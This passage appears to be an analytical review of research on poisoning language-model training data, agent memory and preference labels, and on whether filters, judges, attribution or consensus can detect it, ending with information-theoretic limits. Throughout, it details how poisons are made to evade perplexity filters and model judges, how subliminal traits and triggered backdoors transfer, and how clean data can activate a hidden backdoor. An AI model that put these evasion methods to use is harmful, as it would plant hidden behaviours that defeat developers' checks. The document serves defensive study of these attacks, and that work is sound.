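A model judge can check for a wider range of problems. Chaudhari and colleagues used one, Qwen2-32B, to rate answers for bias from 1 (minimal) to 10 (extreme). They gave it general instructions because a developer wouldn't know which bias to expect. The poisons received low scores, with a distribution indistinguishable from that of clean examples. But the clean examples came from other tasks, such as news summaries and story writing. Clean summaries of the same product reviews would have been a stricter comparison,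 since a judge might give those even lower scores.

This is the only test by Chaudhari and colleagues that comes close to being adaptive. While preparing the poisons, they had a smaller Qwen2 model rate each answer for bias and explain its rating, and the writing model then revised the answer. The average score was 1.6 after repeated revision, compared with 2.8 for answers written in a single attempt. The attacker optimised against a stand-in for the developer's judge, much as an attacker with limited knowledge trains a surrogate classifier. The stand-in came from the same model family as the judge, which may have made the poison more likely to pass.

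Chaudhari and colleagues compared only the bias scores of the two versions, so it is unclear how much the revision weakened the poison. The revised poisons still made the model recommend the shop 69.4% of the time, so the loss can't have been severe. The revision may not have been necessary, since a score of 2.8 is already low on a ten-point scale. Chaudhari and colleagues didn't filter the data and retrain the model, but if a filter can't distinguish the poison from clean data, most of the effect should survive.

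In *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2024), 52 poisoned examples, or 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers about one politician from 0% to 40%. Filtering by quality worked better here, and the paper reports that it was an effective defence. This may be because a hostile answer to a neutral question is also a poor answer, whereas a good product summary followed by a recommendation is still a good summary. The attack used a simple method to make its poison, so the result doesn't show how well the filter would work against poison revised to score highly on quality.

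### Poison made of ordinary questions

In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea tested filters on poison with no slanted or harmful content. Their attacker contributes data to a fine-tuning project to make the finished model reveal other people's questions. The poisons contain ordinary mathematics questions, arranged so that the model learns to produce a question when someone names a topic. With 100 poisons among 5,040 clean examples, one model reproduced 8.44% of the other contributors' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38% without poison.

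They applied three anomaly detectors, CVDD, DATE and SIK, to the instructions, the responses, and both together. Each detector flagged the most unusual 2% of examples after removing duplicates. They also used a model judge to check whether each example fitted the task, answered the question and respected safety and privacy. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. The table gives results for the other four and the judge. The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

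| Filter | Text examined | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 38.8% | 36.9% | 0.378 |
| CVDD | Both | 14.3% | 13.6% | 0.139 |
| DATE | Instructions | 40.0% | 2.0% | 0.038 |
| SIK | Responses | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.020 |
| Model judge | Both | 4.1% | 1.7% | 0.024 |

The judge did no better than chance. Its recall and precision imply that it flagged between 4% and 5% of the clean examples and about the same share of the poisons. This is understandable, because each poison meets the criteria the judge was given, and nothing about a single mathematics question suggests that it will help to expose someone else's question.

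The 40% recall for DATE is less impressive than it looks because it probably rests on only a handful of distinct poisoned instructions. Many of the originals were probably identical, and duplicates were removed before the detectors ran. Two hits among five distinct instructions would produce the reported figures. A filter that examines the whole set could have used the repetition as a clue if the duplicates had been left in.

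CVDD, applied to responses, removed 38.8% of the poisons and only about 1.3% of the clean examples. The effect would probably have survived with the remaining 60 or so of 100 poisons, unless the removed ones happened to be the most potent. When Furukawa and Oprea used 50 poisons instead of 100, the same model reproduced 8.84% of the other contributors' questions, slightly more than before. They didn't retrain the model on filtered data to check whether the effect survived.

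The poisons were designed to increase extraction and were not adapted to any of the filters. They passed because the attack works with ordinary material, and there is no sign that passing made them less effective.

Restricting what a contributor can write had a clearer effect in some cases. In a second version of the attack, the attacker could only send prompts to a chatbot, which wrote the questions and answers. On the mathematics dataset, the share of questions that the same model reproduced fell from 8.44% to 3.49%. Results on a second dataset were mixed, with the restricted attack doing slightly better for two of the four models.

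### A worked curve from an agent's memory

Testing a single perplexity cutoff shows only one point on the trade-off between stopping poison and keeping clean data. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026) tested four cutoffs in *MemPoison*, but they poisoned an AI agent's long-term memory rather than its training data, so the model's weights never changed. The agent saves statements from conversations and retrieves relevant ones when it answers later questions. The attacker plants a false statement that contains a trigger, and the agent retrieves it when a later question contains the same trigger.

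The filter used GPT-2, an older language model, to calculate the perplexity of each statement before the agent saved it, and discarded statements above the cutoff. The table gives the attack success rate, the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions, and the success rate of a cruder attack that attached the same trigger to the false statement.

| Perplexity cutoff | MemPoison: success | MemPoison: accuracy on ordinary questions | Trigger simply attached: success |
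|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 40% | 71% | 0% |
| 100 | 66% | 78% | 19% |
| 150 | 87% | 85% | 55% |
| 200 | 88% | 86% | 59% |

Tightening the cutoff from 200 to 150 hardly affected the attack or the agent. Tightening it to 75 more than halved the attack's success rate, but also lowered the agent's accuracy by 14 points because the filter discarded useful memories along with the false ones. The strictest filter stopped the crude attack completely, but MemPoison still succeeded 40% of the time.

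MemPoison and the crude attack used the same trigger, so comparing them also shows how fluency changed the poison's effect. Wang and colleagues put the trigger and the false statement into one coherent sentence instead of placing them side by side. This more natural wording made the poison stealthier. When the agent stored everything unchanged, it also raised the success rate from 91% to 99% for a personal assistant and from 48% to 94% for a medical one.

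Modern memory systems summarise conversations and discard what seems unimportant, which often removes or rewrites a trigger. Wang and colleagues adapted their attack to this kind of filtering by optimising the trigger to resemble a name, since summaries tend to preserve names, and to make the statement easy to retrieve. They didn't optimise it for low perplexity, so the curve probably understates what an informed attacker could achieve against a strict perplexity filter.

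Each statement enters the memory whole or not at all. If the statements that pass are about equally effective, the fall in success from 88% to 40% suggests that roughly 45% of those accepted at a cutoff of 200 also pass at 75. An attacker who could predict GPT-2's scores and submitted only statements below 75 might then succeed nearly 88% of the time at the strictest cutoff. Summarising would make the scores harder to predict, because the filter scores the version the agent is about to save.

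The cutoffs can't be transferred to fine-tuning data because perplexity depends on the scoring model and the kind of text. Values of 75 to 200 under GPT-2 don't show where to set a cutoff for Gemma2-27B. The shape of the curve is more likely to transfer, since any perplexity filter strict enough to remove fairly natural poison will also remove some natural clean text.

### Preference data

All of these filter tests used instructions, pre-training text or memory entries, and none used preference pairs. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark, covers poisoned preference data, but Sun and colleagues describe it as an evaluation of backdoors with explicit triggers. Such an evaluation measures how vulnerable models are, not how much effect preference poison keeps when an attacker builds it to pass a known filter.

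Perplexity filters can't detect flipped preference labels, but a developer could use a trusted reward model to estimate the probability of each label and discard the unlikely ones. Under the standard preference model, if the reward model scores response A higher than response B by 2, a label marking B as preferred has a probability of 12%. A filter that discards labels with a probability below 20% would remove it.

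An attacker who knew this cutoff would flip labels only where the two responses were closer in quality. When training starts from a model that agrees with the trusted one, the push that a label gives to the difference between the two rewards is proportional to

1 − (probability of the label)

The flipped label in the example has a push of 0.88. The strongest flipped label that passes the filter has a probability of 20% and a push of 0.80, so passing the filter reduces the attacker's push by only about 9%. Raising the cutoff to 50% would limit the push to 0.50, but the filter would then discard every honest label that disagreed with the reward model, including 12% of the labels on pairs like the one in the example. The developer collects preference data partly to learn from those disagreements.

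The calculation treats each label separately. Many small effects could still add up if the flipped pairs all favoured the same trait, such as flattery or a particular brand, and they could largely cancel out if the pairs had nothing in common.

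## Poisons whose effect is spread thinly over many examples

Small biases can also add up across ordinary training text. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that never mentions the trait, which they called subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as described by Blank, Bhatia and colleagues in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a teacher model receives a standing instruction to love owls and then writes lists of numbers. The experimenters discard any output that refers to the trait and fine-tune a second copy of the same original model, the student, on the rest. The student develops a preference for owls too. The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed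 the general result for number lists on an open model, though the size of the effect differed for some animals.

A filter that judges each example separately can barely detect poison spread this thinly. Suppose some measurable feature of the text is on average 0.05 standard deviations higher in the teacher's lists than in clean ones. A filter with a 5% false positive rate on this feature would catch only about 5.5% of the poisons. But the average over 10,000 poisons would differ from the clean average by five standard errors, far too much to be chance. Training adds up the small effects of all the examples in a similar way. A developer could average over the dataset too, but would have to know which feature to measure and its normal value.

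### How the trait passes to the student

Zur and colleagues offered an early explanation called token entanglement. They argued that raising the probability of a certain number also slightly raises the probability of a certain animal, because the model's output probabilities depend on one another. Schrodi and colleagues then left the entangled tokens out of the training data, and the trait still transferred. They traced the signal to divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different next tokens. Both accounts locate the signal, but Blank and colleagues point out that neither explains how numbers change a preference.

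Their own explanation uses steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that, when added to the activations of one of the model's layers, pushes the model's behaviour in some direction. Let h(s, x) be the original model's activations on prompt x under the standing instruction s, and let h′ be the student's activations after fine-tuning. Then

v_teacher = average over x of [ h(trait, x) − h(neutral, x) ]

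v_student = average over x of [ h′(neutral, x) − h(neutral, x) ]

Blank and colleagues compared two vectors, the average change that the instruction causes in the teacher and the average change that fine-tuning causes in the student. The student's vector became steadily more similar to the teacher's during training. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the lists, almost none of the trait passed to the student. The lists did transmit the trait when they added the vector to the teacher and left out the instruction. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the behaviour.

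This explains why subliminal learning usually fails between different models. A steering vector affects meaning, but it also leaves model-specific traces in the output. Once the experimenters discard all text whose meaning relates to the trait, only those traces remain, and a different model can't use them. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, a preference transferred more strongly if the teacher's vector could by itself change the model's stated favourite (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals the vector had no such effect, and none of those preferences transferred.

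The explanation is incomplete, since neither adding nor removing the student's vector accounts for the whole effect. In Blank and colleagues' tests, subliminal learning appeared with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, but not when they trained all the weights.

### Phantom Transfer

Requiring a shared original model would severely limit an attacker. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues avoided this requirement by replacing the number lists with answers to ordinary instructions. Their teacher model gave short answers while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then discarded every answer that a keyword search or a model judge linked to the target. What remained looked like data for teaching a model to be concise.

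Draganov and colleagues fine-tuned four student models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2. They asked each one 50 versions of a question such as what its favourite country was, and counted an answer as a success if it named the target. The attack success rate averaged 51% over 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, compared with 0.25% after training on clean short answers. Poison written by Gemma-3 worked on GPT-4.1, so the teacher and student didn't have to be the same model. The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between the targets and subtle habits of wording, which can appear in short answers to ordinary questions but not in number lists.

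According to the paper's abstract, the attack works whatever the target is, but the paper's tables don't support this. In another test with 30 public figures, the success rate on the largest student rose by at least 10 percentage points for 11 of them and didn't rise at all for 7. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the pro-Stalin poison never succeeded more than 2% of the time.

### What the defences removed and what survived

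The paper's eleven data-level defences include a control that deletes 10% of the data at random. Two of the others filter by word frequency, and two use a model judge. One word-frequency filter and one judge had no information about the attack. The other word-frequency filter compared the poison with a clean version of the same dataset, and the other judge was given information about the attack. The table shows the recall of each filter on poison written by Gemma-3.

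| Filter | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 4.1% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Word frequency, with clean version | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Uninformed judge | 0.3% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Informed judge | 1.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.8% |

The basic word-frequency filter flagged 3.6% of examples in a clean dataset and the uninformed judge flagged 7.8%, so neither could usefully distinguish this poison from clean data.

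The judges did much better on older attacks. The uninformed judge caught every example of a backdoor with a fixed trigger word, and the informed judge caught every example of two attacks that use harmless-looking facts to change a model's behaviour more broadly. A stronger judge model caught all 1,035 examples of each of two attacks that hide answers in innocent-looking word choices, and flagged no clean examples. This test was fairly easy because the clean examples had a visibly different format.

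The informed judge had low recall partly because of how the researchers made the poison. They had already used the same judge model, with a description of the attack, to rate every answer three times, and had kept only answers that it rated zero each time. The poison therefore came from roughly the set of answers that this judge would pass. This makes the experiment a good test of adaptive poison, since the effect survived strict selection against a known filter, but it shows much less about how a different judge model would have done.

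The next table shows attack success rates for one student, GPT-4.1 mini, after each defence.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Informed judge | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Paraphrasing | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
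| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Individual figures are noisy because each comes from one training run and about 50 questions. For example, with OLMo-2 as the student, deleting 10% of the data at random appeared to raise the pro-Stalin rate from 2% to 35%.

Paraphrasing, in which another model rewrote every answer, had the most consistent effect. On GPT-4.1 mini, the Reagan rate was 24% after paraphrasing, compared with 78% after random deletion, though the UK rate was higher, at 52% compared with 36%. On GPT-4.1, the Catholicism rate was 44%, compared with 64%. The average over all 16 combinations of student and target was 35.9% after paraphrasing and 55.7% after random deletion, a reduction of about a third. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing, but they are right that it didn't reliably stop the attack.

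The researchers trained the classifier on thousands of labelled examples of clean data and of poison for each of the four targets, an advantage no real developer would have. It still identified the right one of five classes only 40% of the time (the figure in the paper's main text is roughly 30%), compared with 20% for guessing. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, and Stalin was the target it recognised best, with an F1 score of 0.60 compared with 0.26 to 0.42 for the others. The size of the filtered dataset doesn't explain why the attack failed, because more poisons remained for Stalin than for Reagan or the UK. This result is an exception to the abstract's claim that even someone who knows exactly how the attacker placed the poison can't filter it out.

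Spectral signatures and SPECTRE, which filter using embeddings, need a clean majority to compare the poison with, but these datasets contained no clean examples. The researchers also took the embeddings from a general-purpose sentence model instead of a trial model trained on the suspect data, so they didn't test whether training would have made the poison easier to detect.

### The share of poison the attack needs

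Using entirely poisoned datasets makes filtering look worse in another way, because no filter can lower their poison share. Even if a filter had 80% recall, the remaining examples would all be poison. Draganov and colleagues found that the effect depends on this share, not on the number of poisons; 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In a dataset that is 40% poison, a filter with 50% recall and a 5% false positive rate would reduce the share to about 26%, which might weaken the attack noticeably.

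The attacker also needs open-ended prompts. A dataset of 5,000 poisoned answers to very open-ended prompts made Gemma-3 name the target more than half the time. With the same number of moderately open prompts, the rate stayed below 20%. Prompts with only one right answer leave the teacher model little room to express an attitude.

The researchers built a backdoor version with 50% poison. Student models trained on it favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned a particular politician, and neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed this behaviour. Audits of the finished models found problems in some cases, but were less successful when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

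Training on the poisoned data also reduced the model's general ability. GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after training on clean short answers from Gemma-3, but between 23% and 36% after training on the poisoned ones. The drop was smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data, from 70% with clean data to between 56% and 63% with poisoned data. A developer who ran this ordinary test might well reject a model trained on the Gemma-3 poison, even without suspecting an attack.

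A contractor who supplies 1% of a developer's data probably couldn't use this attack, whereas Chaudhari and colleagues slanted a model's answers with an even smaller share. The success of a backdoor with a fixed trigger depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, to produce gibberish after a trigger. Attacks with 100 poisoned documents failed, but 250 were enough at every model size. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

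The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning experiments with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples. The success of a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests depended mainly on the number of poisons. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so they do little to weaken what the model has learned about it.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make thinly spread poison with a trigger take effect. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular user name. A student model trained only on these lists never answered in German. A student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 clean lists for other users answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

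Training on the poison alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so the extra training time wasn't the reason. Using twenty times as much poison without clean data produced German in at most 4% of answers. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the share of answers in German peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when all or none were. One exception was a smaller model, Gemma-3-4b, which reached 74% in one run on 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones.

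Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Every poison contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Training tends to keep weights small, which gives most of the credit to whichever feature is stronger. Suppose the task has size 3 and the trigger size 1, so the strength of the trait is

3u + w

where u and w are the learned weights. The poisons require 3u + w = 1. The smallest weights that satisfy this, measured by u² + w², are u = 0.3 and w = 0.1. A question that contains the trigger but has nothing to do with lists then has a trait strength of only 0.1. Clean lists contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they add the requirement 3u = 0. Now w has to be 1, and the same question has a trait strength of 1.

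Clean data can strengthen a poison even without hidden signals from a teacher model. Clarke and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, including 500 that carried a white patch and a wrong label. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the same kinds raised the rate at which the patch caused errors on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%. The clean data had to resemble the poison closely, and unrelated instruction data weakened the German backdoor.

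A developer who tests a contractor's data by fine-tuning a model on it alone could therefore find nothing wrong, and then activate a backdoor by mixing that data with clean data. Dilution is safer against a trait that has no trigger. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), replacing 5% to 20% of a biased teacher's output with text from a trusted, less capable model weakened the hidden preference, but the student also learned less of the skill the developer wanted.

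### Overt text that transferred less

Making a poison stealthier doesn't always weaken it. Draganov and colleagues found that the subtle poison from their main experiments, with every mention of the target removed, usually influenced students far more than text that openly praised the target. To produce the open text, they used a steering vector to make Gemma-3-4B write 10,000 answers with an obvious attitude to the target, and filtered none of them out. Students trained on these answers named the target or something closely related to it less than 20% of the time in most settings, and 26% at most. Changing the teacher's size, the steered layer or the target didn't help.

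The researchers describe this result as confusing. It conflicts with the idea that a poison's visible content determines its effect, since an informed judge would have easily found much of the overt text. But they changed both how the teacher produced the text and how obvious it was. A direct test of the trade-off would train one student on all the original teacher's answers, including those that mention the target, and another on an equally large sample of the answers that passed the filters. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the filters removed some of the most potent examples.

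Blank and colleagues transmitted traits with steered text, but their teacher and student were copies of the same model. Steering may mostly add traces specific to the model, while an instruction also changes wording in ways that other models can learn from. This explanation would fit both sets of results, though neither paper tested it.

### Tracing the effect back to examples

Because the text itself reveals so little, one response is to ask which examples cause the behaviour. Data attribution estimates this from gradients. A common version is

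influence(z) = g_z · H⁻¹ g_q

where g_z is the gradient of the loss on the training example z, g_q is the gradient on an answer that shows the unwanted behaviour, and H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The score is high if training on z would also make the unwanted answer more likely. A filter can then discard the highest-scoring examples, whatever they contain.

*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested this on number lists with three models and three animals for each. The best method, EK-FAC, uses an approximation of H. It worked well on one model's preference for dogs. The 30% of lists with the highest scores were enough to transmit the full preference, and training on only the lowest-scoring lists reduced the preference below the original model's level. The same model's preference for elephants was harder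 to filter out. On another model, the scores for whole lists were almost useless for every animal except dogs.

Masking individual tokens worked better than discarding whole lists, perhaps because the signal sits in a few tokens scattered across many lists. Divergence tokens were usually an even better guide, but finding them requires several teachers with different preferences, which a developer facing an unknown attacker won't have. EK-FAC has a similar weakness because the developer must specify the unwanted behaviour before calculating g_q. Weckbecker and colleagues concluded that attribution isn't reliable enough for this purpose, even though they didn't test it on poison designed to get low scores.

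### Agreement among several sources

A developer who buys data from several suppliers can look for what the datasets have in common. Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, train a separate model on each supplier's data and then have the models jointly write new responses to all the prompts. In the simplest version, the score of each possible next token v is

s(v) = min over i of πᵢ(v)

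where πᵢ(v) is the probability that model i gives to the token. The method rescales the scores to sum to 1, picks a token and repeats. If one model gives "panda" a probability of 30% and another gives it 2%, its score is 2% before rescaling. Finally, the developer trains a fresh model on the new responses. A second version keeps only the changes from the original model that all the models share.

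Narang and colleagues tested the second version on two datasets that both taught a model to end its answers with a joke. One also carried a hidden preference for pandas, and the other a hidden preference for eagles. The final model still added a joke 86% of the time, and its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. A model trained on the pooled data kept more of the unwanted preferences.

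Narang and colleagues' method assumes that the developer knows where each example came from, and that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than any one unwanted trait. In a test with four sources, a looser rule accepted anything that three of them supported. Bad medical advice then appeared in 1 of 80 final answers when one source taught it, and in 36 of 80 when three did. An attacker could create the necessary agreement by posing as several suppliers, but the method hasn't been tested against suppliers who adapt to it. Using different models to write the data wouldn't prevent this attack. When Draganov and colleagues mixed answers from two teachers that favoured the same target, GPT-4.1 mini still named it 22% to 44% of the time. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) adds that consensus doesn't prevent subliminal learning from any individual dataset, so it can't help a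 developer who has only one.

### Hidden signals in preference labels

Preference labels can carry a hidden signal even when the developer writes all the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had an unbiased student model write five number lists for each prompt. A judge model with a hidden preference for one animal then labelled one list as preferred and another as rejected. Training on these labels shifted the student's own preference towards the judge's animal. The shift was 5.5 for cats and 9.5 for lions, compared with 6.5 and 1.4 for ordinary subliminal learning on the same scale. Swapping the preferred and rejected lists pushed the student away from cats. The effect was weakest for pandas.

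Magistrali and colleagues say the labels carry one bit per pair. But their judge also chose which two of the five lists to compare, which allows 20 possible choices, or about 4.3 bits. An annotator who only labels pairs someone else selected would have less influence. The judge and student were also copies of the same model, so the experiment doesn't show that a human annotator, or a different model, could do the same.

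Selecting from existing preference data can avoid that restriction. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), chosen subsets of an ordinary preference dataset made several student models more sycophantic or misaligned. The paper also tests a detection method, SALVE, which searches for the standing instruction that would best help a model predict the labels. The instructions it found revealed the hidden trait on the selected subsets and were almost always generic on random ones. The developer doesn't need to know the trait in advance, but because SALVE examines the dataset as a whole, it doesn't identify which pairs to discard.

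## Must an effective poison be detectable?

A dataset can carry clear evidence of poison even when none of its individual examples does. A short argument from information theory shows that effective poison must leave some evidence, because data that change the trained model must differ statistically from clean data by at least as much as the model's behaviour changes. The argument is sound, but detecting that difference may require knowledge that no developer has.

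### From behaviour back to data

Let P be the probability distribution of the datasets that an honest supplier might deliver, and Q the distribution of those that an attacker might deliver. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events E of | P(E) − Q(E) |

The total variation distance (TV) between the distributions of clean and poisoned datasets is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same dataset. A detector's advantage is the share of poisoned datasets it flags minus the share of clean datasets it flags. No detector's advantage can exceed the TV, and the best possible detector reaches it. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, express the same limit as an error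 rate. If poisoned and clean datasets are equally likely, the best detector is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2.

The developer runs the same training procedure on whatever dataset arrives, with random choices that don't depend on who supplied it. The data-processing inequality therefore applies: no procedure can make two distributions easier to tell apart than they already were. Anyone who could tell the trained models apart could tell the datasets apart equally well, by training a model on the dataset first. Asking the model a question and checking for the attacker's behaviour is one more step of processing, so

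(success rate after poisoned data) − (success rate after clean data) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The left side is the poison's potency, measured as an attack success rate. If the attack succeeds 80% of the time after training on poisoned data and never after training on clean data, the total variation distance is at least 0.8, and the best detector is wrong at most 10% of the time. If clean models already behave as the attacker wants 30% of the time, the distance is only guaranteed to be at least 0.5.

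The proof also supplies a detector. The developer trains a model, asks the question, and flags the dataset if the model gives the attacker's answer. This catches 80% of poisoned datasets and flags no clean ones. If every poisoned model has an independent 80% chance of giving the attacker's answer to each question, a developer who asks five questions misses only 0.03% of poisoned datasets.

The argument is just as strong when there are few poisons. Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 poisons to make a model recommend an invented shop 69.4% of the time, so their clean and poisoned datasets must have been at least about 0.69 apart. A developer who knew the shop's name could have found the difference with a text search.

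A developer can also use the inequality as a defense, by deliberately making the two distributions similar. Suppose 50 of 50,000 training examples are poisons, and the developer trains many classifiers, each on 100 examples drawn at random. Only about 9.5% of the classifiers receive any poison, so an attack can shift the vote for any answer by at most 9.5 points and can't overturn a lead of more than 19 points. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to combinations of random sampling and random noise. The developer doesn't have to detect the poison, but classifiers trained on so few examples, or on noisy ones, are usually less accurate.

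### What the best detector knows

Developers have less information than the best possible detector would. Pichler and colleagues compared four levels of information. At the highest level, the detector has the training data and the distributions of both clean and backdoored examples. At the second, it has the training data but only the clean distribution, and at the third, it has the training data and only a sample of clean examples. At the lowest, it has the clean sample and the trained model but not the training data.

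They then asked whether a detector that knows only the clean distribution could work against every possible attack. If the number of possible examples is infinite, the detector can do no better than guess in the worst case. If the number is finite, the detector needs a dataset at least about as large as the square root of that number. For an error rate of 10%, that means more than 10³⁶⁹⁷ CIFAR-10-style images. Among the datasets they considered, only a tiny table of flower measurements had a practical minimum, about ten examples. These figures hold even when the clean and backdoored distributions barely overlap, with a total variation distance of 0.999.

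For example, suppose a clean example is equally likely to be any of a vast number of images, and the attacker draws only from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of them. The two distributions hardly overlap, but a developer who doesn't know the secret selection sees random images either way. The developer could tell them apart only by noticing that the attacker's images start to repeat sooner, and even that takes about as many draws as the square root of the number of images in the selection.

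But the theorem covers every possible attack, including poison from which a model learns nothing. A random selection of images has no pattern for a model to learn, so this example doesn't show that an effective poison can be undetectable.

Pichler and colleagues also built a small example in which the poison does work. The filter reduces each example and its label to one number, a position along a fixed line, and checks whether these numbers have the distribution expected of clean data. An attacker who knows the line flips the labels of half the examples and moves the points so that the numbers keep exactly the same distribution. With 150 examples, the filter did not flag the data as unusual (p = 0.24), although the poison moved the classifier's decision boundary. The attack depends on knowing the filter, because along a perpendicular line the poisoned half would have been far from the clean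 half.

A developer can train a trial model and test it with prompts without knowing the attacker's distribution, but at least one prompt has to elicit the poisoned behavior, and for a backdoor that prompt has to contain the trigger. The developer could try many candidate prompts, but clean models also sometimes behave strangely. If each of 10,000 checks has a false alarm rate of 0.1%, testing a clean model will produce about ten false alarms.

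The test must also require a feasible amount of computation. A single training run may be enough if the tester asks the right question. But in general, total variation distance doesn't measure how much computing time a test needs, and cryptography relies on distributions that differ greatly but that no known efficient procedure can tell apart.

### Detecting a poisoned set without finding the poisons

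A developer who knows that a dataset is poisoned may still be unable to say which examples to discard. The relevant measure is relative entropy, the quantity written KL in the earlier formula for perplexity. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give to an example, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. As *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) explains for hidden radio signals, it adds up over independent observations, which total variation distance does not. Pinsker's inequality connects the two:

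TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Suppose poisoned examples differ from clean ones by 0.001 nats each. A shift of about 0.045 standard deviations in one feature of the text, close to the 0.05 in the earlier number-list example, produces this difference. A test on one example then has an advantage of at most √0.0005, or 0.022.

Ten thousand such examples have a total KL divergence of 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then sets no limit on how well a test can distinguish poisoned data from clean data, because its upper bound is greater than 1. The average of the shifted feature lies 4.5 standard errors from its clean value, so a developer who knew which feature to average could tell a fully poisoned dataset from a clean one with false positive and false negative rates of about 1.3% each.

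Now suppose that only half of the 10,000 examples are poisons. The average still lies 2.2 standard errors from the clean value, so a test based on it would wrongly flag clean data about 13% of the time and miss poisoned data equally often. That gives the developer good evidence against the supplier but no useful way to clean the data. Even after the developer discards the 5,000 examples with the highest values of the feature, 49.1% of the remaining examples are poisons.

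Statisticians have studied the first of these tasks separately. Donoho and Jin's *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* describes a test for whether a small fraction of many observations is unusual. The user doesn't have to specify how many are unusual or by how much, but a positive result doesn't show which ones are unusual.

### Diluting thin poison

Clean data weaken thin poison quickly. Let p be the probability of some example in clean data and p(1 + d) its probability among the poisons, where d is small. If poisons make up a share γ of the dataset, the example's overall probability is p(1 + γd). For small differences, relative entropy is about half the average of the squared difference, so the poison share enters as a square:

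divergence per example ≈ γ² × 0.001 nats

When poison makes up 1% of the dataset, the divergence is ten thousand times smaller than in a fully poisoned dataset. The first four columns of the table describe a dataset of 10,000 examples. The last column shows the minimum number of poisons needed for an 80-point effect if the dataset can be as large as necessary.

| Poison share | Divergence per example | Total divergence | Largest possible effect | Poisons needed for an 80-point effect |
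|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 nats | 10 nats | No limit | 1,280 |
| 10% | 0.00001 nats | 0.1 nats | 22 points | 12,800 |
| 1% | 0.0000001 nats | 0.001 nats | 2.2 points | 128,000 |

The limit of 2.2 points applies to every behaviour the attacker might want, and it holds even if the developer runs no filter. Phantom Transfer showed this kind of dependence on poison share in practice, though nobody has measured the divergence of those poisons. Poison too thin for any per-example filter to catch is harmless in such small amounts.

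An attacker who wants the poisoning to stay undetectable across the whole dataset can therefore increase the number of thin poisons only in proportion to the square root of the dataset's size. With a hundred times as much data, the attacker can hide ten times as many poisons. Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015), in *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, derived the same square-root law for the amount of information a sender can hide in a noisy channel.

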